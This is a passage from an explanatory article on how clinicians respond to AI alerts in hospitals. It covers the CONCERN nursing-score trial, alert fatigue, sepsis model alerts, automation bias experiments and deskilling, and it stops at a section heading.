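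The table lists the preprint's counts of patients' first events. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, and a ratio below 1 means fewer events on the CONCERN units.

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
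| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

Patients on the CONCERN units were about a third less likely to die and a quarter more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The preprint also reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its own averages, 158 and 173 hours, differ by about 9%.

The reduction in deaths is large for an icon that doesn't interrupt anyone, and it should be read cautiously. NEJM Journal Watch gives mortality as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. But those are raw rates, and by chance the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units while the CONCERN group had only 9. The hazard ratio adjusts for time in intensive care. Applying it to the usual-care rate gives one death avoided for about every 300 patients.

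The other reason is how the trial counted deaths. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, so a system that increases transfers can lower the number of first-event deaths without saving anyone. This is unlikely to explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 60 fewer transfers and 130 more deaths than it did. Even if all 60 extra transferred patients had later died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

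The developers think the system saved lives through the extra transfers, because doctors moved patients before they collapsed. Rossetti supports this with an analysis of 54 patients whose score had risen in the 48 hours before an unexpected transfer. Those who died had all waited at least 36 hours, and each hour of delay was associated with 28% higher odds of death. Compounded over 36 hours, that rate would multiply the odds about 7,000 times, so with so few patients the estimate can show little more than that longer delays were associated with higher odds of death. Peter Liu, commenting on the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

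Rossetti also discloses that she is a named inventor on a US patent application related to CONCERN. The National Institute of Nursing Research funded the trial, but the team treats the algorithm as intellectual property and does not share it, so it is harder for outsiders to check the model.

### If clinicians watch less because they trust the score

CONCERN depends on nurses making checks that nobody requires. Rossetti said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it "would not work without" their decisions and expert opinions. But its score could discourage those checks. A nurse who is slightly uneasy about a patient might see a green icon and leave the next blood pressure reading until the scheduled round. The record then contains one fewer entry, and the icon stays green. The hospital's schedule still guarantees enough vital signs to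 calculate NEWS, but it doesn't guarantee the extra entries that CONCERN's signal largely comes from.

The opposite error is also possible. A yellow icon may prompt a nurse to check more often, and the software would count those extra checks as signs of further concern and might turn the icon red. The developers trained the model on hospital stays from 2015 to 2019, before the trial showed nurses the score, so it could not learn to adjust for either effect.

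Epic's model could lose its input in a similar way if doctors waited for an alert before ordering tests. The figure of 0.47 from Michigan suggests how little information the model would then have, though it is not an exact forecast. Untreated patients would get sicker until their vital signs and blood results raised the score, but by then treatment would be late.

The CONCERN trial does not show whether any of this happens on real wards, because its outcomes did not include how often nurses checked patients or charted. The fall in deaths is some evidence that nurses did not stop watching. But a year may be too short for habits to change, and an overall benefit could hide a gradual decline in observation. The team should be able to use the hospitals' records to compare charting on units that saw the score with charting on units that did not.

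The closest evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals relaxed their documentation rules. According to Rossetti, nurses kept recording vital signs and assessments of breathing and mental function as before, but made fewer routine entries, such as whether the patient was wearing an armband. This suggests that busy nurses keep recording the observations they consider important. It is weaker evidence about the effect of trusting an alert, because nurses who trust one might decide that a particular observation is unnecessary.

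Automation could remove the signal even if nurses watch patients as closely as ever. A wearable sensor that records the pulse every minute does so whether or not the nurse is worried, so the number of readings no longer reflects the nurse's concern. Software that listens at the bedside and writes the notes could have a similar effect on comments. Rossetti expects AI to force new patterns of documentation and practice. Developers can retrain a model when charting habits change, but only if the new records still show which patients the nurse chose to check.

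## How frequent false alarms lower the response to true ones

An alert helps only if a clinician acts on it. Clinicians who receive many alerts, most of them unhelpful, may start paying less attention to all of them, including the correct ones. Researchers call this alert fatigue. They first studied it with bedside monitors, whose alarms sound when a reading leaves its set range, and with the warnings that pop up when a doctor prescribes a drug.

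### Overload and desensitization

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two explanations. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more messages than they have time to sort through, so they skim or dismiss them, including useful ones. The second is desensitization, in which clinicians who have seen the same message many times, usually for no good reason, stop reacting to it even when they have time to read it.

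The two explanations lead to different predictions. If overload is the cause, clinicians should respond worst when several alerts arrive together or the patient is complicated, and respond better when the burden falls. If desensitization is the cause, they should respond well to a new alert at first and less well as the months pass, however busy they are. More staff would help an overloaded nurse but not one who has learned to ignore the alert.

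In laboratory experiments, people tend to learn to respond to an unreliable alarm about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. If one alarm in ten is true and all of them sound the same, someone who answers one in ten will, on average, miss nine out of ten true alarms. They will miss far fewer if they have some other way to tell which alarms are true.

Ancker and colleagues tested the explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

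Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With four reminders and an acceptance rate of 14%, the clinician would accept 0.56, so the fourth reminder would add nothing to the number accepted. But the analysis mostly compared different clinicians, so it cannot show that sending one clinician more reminders would have this effect.

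Other results fit overload less well. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference, although a yearly total is a crude measure of how rushed someone is at the moment an alert appears. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what would be expected from overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the clinicians' patients differed in some hidden way, such as how many medicines they took.

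To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The researchers found no evidence of desensitization.

This was a weak test because six reminders are few, and the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so many may have stopped reacting to pop-ups before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their own finding about repeats fits either explanation, since a clinician may dismiss a repeated reminder for lack of time or because they have learned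 that repeats are worthless. They may also have had a good reason to reject it the first time that still holds.

Doctors describe both processes. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One said that fatigue came in waves, when tasks had built up. Some said that a mistake or a change of role had broken their habit of clicking through alerts, but the habit tended to return. New doctors also picked it up by watching colleagues dismiss alerts, so some may never have had a period of reading them carefully.

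### How quickly nurses answer bedside alarms

In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. At the time, there was little direct evidence that false alarms slowed nurses down. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for such evidence in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours.

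Up to six small cameras in each room recorded the patient, the monitor and the doors. Reviewers then judged whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it was correct and that staff acted on it or should have. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 13% were actionable in intensive care and 1% on the ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

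| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Time until nurses had answered half | Time until nurses had answered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
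| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, nurses' typical response time was ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Both patterns are consistent with alarm fatigue. But the sample was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or how ill the patient was, and a nurse may also have responded slowly because she knew that a particular baby kept kicking off the sensor.

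The same group then filmed more nurses and did adjust for such factors. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports a total of 551 hours of video, covering 38 nurses and 100 patients. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or one in 235, were actionable. The median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how fast the nurse came.

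The larger study therefore undermines the simplest version of the theory, in which each burst of false alarms makes the nurse slower to answer the next one. False alarms may still slow nurses' responses over a longer period. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. This difference could arise because years of false alarms had taught nurses to wait, or because experienced nurses were better at judging which alarms could wait. Workload mattered too, since nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with more than two in 10.6.

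The other differences suggest that nurses were judging risk. They answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They came about twice as fast if an earlier alarm from the same patient had needed action, and about twice as slowly if family members were in the room. HealthDay reports that nurses answered the 50 actionable alarms in about a minute on average. Fifty alarms from one unit is a small sample, and that average could include a long delay, but the alarms these nurses ignored appear to have been mostly ones that needed no action.

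Waiting can be sensible when most alarms stop by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waited 30 seconds before getting up would have avoided most of the trips, but would have reached every baby in real trouble 30 seconds later.

Nurses can sort alarms this way only if they know something about the patient. In the 2015 study, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but the message gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse who had recently seen the patient could make a reasonable guess about the cause. If nurses observe their patients less, they will have less information to base that guess on, and false alarms will probably do more harm.

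### The pause at Michigan

Prediction software produces far fewer messages than a bedside monitor, but each alert calls for someone to assess a patient. The University of Michigan paused the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' account against the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached the threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, there were 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients (9%). Three weeks after those first cases, there were 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients (21%). Two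 weeks later, the daily total had passed 1,500.

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the later count included fewer of the healthier patients. This explains part of the rise in the percentage, since even the original 953 alerts would have been 14% of the later count of 6,634 patients. The cancellations cannot explain the 43% rise in the number of alerts. The additional 410 alerts a day probably came from very sick patients arriving with COVID-19.

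At these rates, a nurse with five patients would go from about one alert every two days to one every day. The count leaves out repeat alerts on the same day, and the increase came when staff were already stretched. The complaints came within weeks of the change, which fits overload better than a gradual loss of interest. But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded to the alerts, so the count shows only that the burden grew.

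They also did not measure how many of the extra alerts were false. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly flagged serious illness but could still be useless to a nurse who already knew about it. Hospitals had also built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

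Epic says its model produces fewer alerts than older tools. Emily Barey, the company's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that it flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a set of criteria based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. She said it also identified about 10% more of the patients with sepsis. UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, had 19% fewer alerts with it than with the Modified Early Warning Score.

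The claim is compatible with the complaints from Michigan. If SIRS flagged 100 patients, 8 of whom had sepsis, Epic's model would flag 73, about 9 of them with sepsis, according to Epic's figures. False flags would fall from 92 to 64, but there would still be about seven for each correct one. A hospital that had no sepsis alert before would add all 73 flags. The comparison with SIRS is Epic's own analysis, and Barey gave no patient numbers with it.

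### Recent evidence on AI alerts

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model silently, without showing its alerts to clinicians. In the first two hours of a hospital visit, 13.6% of scores reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores. Sepsis also began early, within 12 hours in 72% of cases. Many true alerts would therefore arrive when false ones were most common and overload would do the most damage. The test could not show whether clinicians would have missed them.

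The best evidence on how staff react comes from studies of wearable sensors like the BioButton. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review, found 48 studies of alerting. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored alarms that could have indicated deterioration, and in some hospitals staff switched the alarms off because earlier experience had worn them out. Not all of these devices use AI, and the review combines studies of very different designs.

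Clinicians also tell researchers that sepsis alerts rarely help them. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of staff opinions, lists frequent false positives and alert fatigue among the reasons for distrust. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." This is what one would expect if alerts often come after the clinician already suspects sepsis.

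Researchers cannot tell from opinions and alert counts whether a clinician who has seen 20 false AI alerts responds worse to a true one. They would have to study AI alerts the way Bonafide and colleagues studied monitors, and for longer. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 hospital studies, only 13 of them on purely AI-based systems. Nearly half of the measurements came from the first six months after a system's launch, which may be too early to detect a gradual decline in response.

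### Why an override rate is a poor measure of fatigue

Many studies measure fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts whose advice clinicians do not follow. Ancker and colleagues cite a range of 49% to 96%. An override is often the right decision because the clinician knows something about the patient that the software does not, so a high rate is not necessarily a sign of fatigue.

Suppose a clinician receives 100 sepsis alerts and 12 are correct, which is about the rate for the first version of Epic's model at Michigan. A clinician who judged every alert perfectly would override 88. One who overrode 88 at random, without reading them, would have the same override rate but would act on only one or two of the 12 correct alerts.

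Changes in the override rate can also mislead, because the rate can fall without any change in how clinicians respond to individual alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Removing half of the alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists always overrode, would be enough to produce this drop. Pharmacists originally overrode 93 of every 100 alerts, so they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

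Counting how many alerts staff acknowledge is no better. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* (2025) reports on an obstetric unit whose rule-based system produced 2,643 alerts in two years. Nurses acknowledged all but 13, and in 52% of cases they chose the response that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way. A nurse could choose that option because it was true or because it was the quickest way to clear the screen, so the acknowledgement count doesn't show how much attention the alerts received.

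A better method is to have experts examine the records and decide which overrides were mistakes. Ancker and colleagues describe one such review, of interaction alerts for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts the clinician had received at the same time. This finding comes closer than any override rate to showing that unhelpful alerts make clinicians miss important ones, and it suggests that overload is the cause. But the review was retrospective and examined drug alerts, and clinicians may pay more attention to a warning about sepsis than to one about a familiar drug.

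Hospitals could review sepsis alerts in the same way. Reviewers would need to establish whether the patient had sepsis and whether the clinician who dismissed the alert had already recognised the condition. Otherwise they would record a missed case when a doctor closed the alert while ordering antibiotics.

The time a clinician spends on an alert is also hard to interpret. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed in 2026 often dismissed familiar alerts within moments and did not feel tired by them, but they found it tiring to work out what unclear alerts meant. A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may therefore have recognised it correctly, while one who takes longer may be confused. Quick dismissal is still risky, since some doctors said that allergy and drug interaction warnings looked much the same.

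As far as the researchers knew, none of those doctors used AI-based alerts. Newton and colleagues expect that such alerts could be more relevant, but also harder to interpret if the information is complex or keeps changing. They also warn that busy doctors who find the alerts usually right may start accepting them without thinking, the opposite danger to fatigue.

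## How clinicians come to follow a wrong alert

Clinicians who accept alerts without thinking show automation bias, giving a computer's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. This leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, such as starting sepsis treatment because of a false alert. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, for example by leaving a confused patient until the next round because no alert has appeared.

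The same ward can have both automation bias, which makes clinicians follow alerts, and alert fatigue, which makes them ignore alerts. A nurse may close most sepsis alerts unread and still carry out every order that comes with a protocol attached. In both cases, the nurse's response no longer depends on the patient's condition. If 12 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct, roughly the rate at Michigan, dismissing them all means missing 12 patients with sepsis, and following them all means treating 88 patients who don't have it.

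Staff who distrust the alerts can still make errors of omission, because a nurse who thinks most alerts are false may still take the absence of one as a good sign. In the 2021 Michigan study, sepsis was only slightly less common in hospitalizations that Epic's model never flagged (5.4%) than in all hospitalizations (6.6%).

People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. A more accurate model could therefore reduce alert fatigue but also make staff more likely to follow the alerts that are still wrong.

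### The sepsis flag in Henderson

Adam Hart has been a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. He told Scientific American that a few years ago, while he was helping out in the emergency department, an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As Hart listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse told him to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

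Doctors give fluids early in sepsis because the condition makes blood vessels widen and leak, and the extra volume helps restore blood pressure. But Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys could not clear fluid properly. He warned that a routine dose could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

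This account comes only from Hart. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on a specific case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment" of its care teams. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* describes the alert as "purportedly" AI-generated. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis or what happened to her afterwards.

The flag may well have been right, since dialysis catheters are a common route for infection. Hart objected to the fluids, and if he was right, the mistake was in choosing the treatment based on the score. A sepsis score estimates the risk of sepsis, not how much fluid a particular patient can tolerate. The fluids came from the protocol, which suited a typical patient better than this one.

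The charge nurse then turned the protocol into an order to start fluids. Most sepsis flags turn out to be false, but neither the flag nor the order showed the uncertainty in the original score. Hart could no longer act on his disagreement with the score without defying the person running the shift.

The charge nurse may not have trusted the software much either. If a patient dies, staff usually have to justify themselves only if they departed from the protocol. So a team can act on a score that none of its members would have found convincing on their own.

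Hospitals have good reason to want a fast, uniform response to sepsis, because delay is dangerous and Medicare measures how often they complete a set of treatment steps for patients who have it. *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI*, a case study by Mednition, which sells the software, reports that the hospital raised its rate from 54% to 90% with an AI tool and a nurse-led protocol. But a rate calculated only for patients with sepsis leaves out patients treated because of a false alert.

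A protocol can require staff to respond to an alert by examining the patient instead of starting treatment. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates that about half of the alerts are false and told Scientific American that the checks pull nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. Kaiser says that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions. Under this kind of rule, a false alert takes staff time but doesn't by itself lead to treatment, such as giving fluid to a patient who can't clear it.

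### Experiments with wrong advice

To measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice from software, researchers deliberately give them wrong advice. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review of the early studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observed that most research found better overall performance with decision support, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in the reviewed studies gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

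In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each, 520 cases in all. The doctors chose a prescription, saw the software's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was right in 70% of cases. Accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. The doctors switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%.

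The 5.2% looks small partly because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice was right. The advice was wrong in 156 cases. Goddard assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the doctors probably answered about half of these cases correctly at first, or about 79, as they did overall. After seeing the wrong advice, they changed 27 of those right answers to wrong ones, or roughly a third.

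The same calculation for the other 364 cases gives about 180 wrong answers that good advice could have corrected. The doctors corrected 68 of them, or 38%. On this rough estimate, they accepted wrong advice almost as readily as right advice, which suggests they had trouble telling the two apart.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

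| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five radiologists, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, points out that the AI was simulated and that the results do not transfer directly to practice. An error rate of 30% straight after ten correct answers would also be unusual in a real product.

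Other studies found lower rates. Radiologists in Milan followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments.

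Rosbach and colleagues studied a task with less clear-cut answers. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a real AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells.

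Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (7%) had changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 had changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one. By that count, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had no time limit. Both results are possible because estimates can get closer to the truth on average while more of them fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. Some of the changes may also have been ordinary inconsistency, since an expert who says 26% one day may say 24% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure this.

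Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts followed the AI into error as often with the countdown as without it (19 of 280 estimates in each case), but these errors averaged 27.8 points from the true value with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also relied on the AI more with the countdown, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

A clinician on a ward usually has other patients waiting, and the alert may be hard to check. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and linked automation bias to mental load. They found the bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the computer's output was hard to check. Sepsis is such a diagnosis because no single test can confirm it.

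In 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from following wrong advice from a large language model such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

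Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which version each participant had received. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the cases with errors must have been about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some participants may never have seen the errors.

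The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends little on how accurate that version of ChatGPT was. But every group worked with ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. Every group also took the course, so the training may have helped, though not enough.

Participants in these experiments could reject the advice without consequences, whereas Hart had to contradict the charge nurse, and many nurses in his position might have given way. But participants also knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

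### Missing what the software did not flag

Errors of omission are harder to study because nothing appears on the screen to prompt them. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured them in ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed.

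Reading alone, the typical reader found 71% of those 14 cancers, or about ten. When the AI was on but did not mark the cancer, the typical reader found 39%, or between five and six. The readers had found most of these cancers in the first round, so they had not lost the skill in six weeks.

On 14 cancer-free cases that the AI wrongly marked, the readers did better with the AI than without it, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when reading alone. Only two did when they read it with the AI, which had marked three areas with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. Readers could examine and dismiss a false mark, but they had no mark to check when the AI missed a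 cancer.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers' gaze settled on specific spots 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, treats this drop as the reason readers missed more cancers, writing that the visual search "itself contracted". But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. Some readers probably looked at the right place and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

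A change in attention can also help. In another eye-tracking study, radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The effect on diagnosis depends on whether the AI has marked the right area.

Missed cancers were far more common in Taib and colleagues' test than in ordinary screening, and with only ten readers, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The readers were radiologists, who have to look at every image. A ward nurse may have no scheduled reason to return to a patient for several hours, so the absence of an alert could do more harm on a ward, but experiments on mammograms cannot measure how much more.

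### How a better average can hide harm

Errors of this kind are easy to overlook when software improves performance overall. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the software is right in 90. Clinicians working alone are right in 80, including 8 of the 10 that the software gets wrong. With the software, they are right in 89.5 on average, but in only 4 of those 10.

| Hypothetical example | Right when the software is right (90 cases) | Right when the software is wrong (10 cases) | Total right |
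|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Software alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Clinicians with software | 85.5 | 4 | 89.5 |

Clinicians made 9.5 more correct decisions overall with the software, because they gained 13.5 where it was right and lost 4 where it was wrong. A hospital that compared only the totals would see the average improvement but miss the four patients who would have received the right decision with the software off. If the software tends to fail on one kind of patient, such as people on dialysis, the losses will fall mostly on those patients.

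The gain also depends on the software's accuracy, which for sepsis models varies between hospitals. In the example, clinicians with the software get 95% of cases right when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Working alone, they get 80% right in both sets of cases. If those rates stay the same, clinicians get more cases right alone when the software is right in fewer than about 73 of 100 cases.

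A clinician can follow a wrong alert without being biased. If they know that the software is right more often than they are, and they have no other evidence about the patient, it is reasonable to follow it, even though they will sometimes be wrong as a result. Automation bias occurs when there is evidence against the output and the clinician ignores it or never looks for it. Counting changes from right to wrong answers does not distinguish bias from reasonable reliance, so the rates in these experiments probably include some reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

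### When clinicians reject correct advice

The same experiments also contain evidence that clinicians fail to follow correct advice. In Goddard's study, the doctors ended up right in 58.3% of cases, but would have been right in 70% if they had always followed the advice. On the estimate above, they left more than 60% of their correctable mistakes uncorrected.

Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathology experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the suggestion was correct. They concluded that automation bias was probably not the main bias. On average, the experts' final answers gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates (0.55) than to the AI's (0.44). People generally move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, although moving about 50% of the way is reasonable if the advice is independent and well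 meant.

By that standard, the experts gave the AI's advice a sensible weight on average, but they were less good at adjusting that weight from case to case. When the AI's estimate was worse than their own, they relied on it less but still moved towards it. The screen also showed explanations of how the AI had reached its estimate, and these may have increased the experts' trust in it.

In the largest of these studies, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians at 98 Chinese institutions each wrote treatment plans for nine cases: three unaided, three with a reference search tool and three with an AI system. A panel of senior specialists had set requirements for each case, and the researchers scored each plan from 0 to 100 by how well it met them.

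Physicians' plans averaged 66.3 with the AI and 53.4 without it. But the AI's own plans for the same cases scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it. The AI's plans were also shorter, so the physicians did not score lower simply because they wrote less.

This suggests that the physicians left much useful advice out of their plans, but the comparison has weaknesses. The AI plans that were scored came from an additional run using the physicians' answer format, so they were not exactly the plans the physicians had seen. A physician may also leave out a requirement that seems too obvious to write down. Several of the researchers work for the company that developed the system. No patient received treatment based on any of the plans.

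Clinicians can follow too much wrong advice and too little correct advice at the same time. Telling them to be more sceptical would lead them to reject more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice. To reduce both errors, they need to recognise when the software is wrong. This often requires evidence that the software lacks or the protocol ignores, such as a dialysis catheter below a patient's collarbone.

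## What happens to unaided skill after routine use of AI

Clinicians who can recognise a wrong alert have usually learned to do so by judging many patients for themselves. They may get less of this practice when software shows its assessment first. Deskilling is a clinician's loss of a skill because software now does the task. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire the skill because software did the task from the start.

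Both affect unaided performance, which is how well a clinician does the task with the software off. Automation bias is a separate problem because it occurs while the software is on. The British mammography readers who missed unmarked cancers with the AI on still had the skill to find them, whereas deskilled readers could no longer find them even with the AI off.

### How a skill can fade

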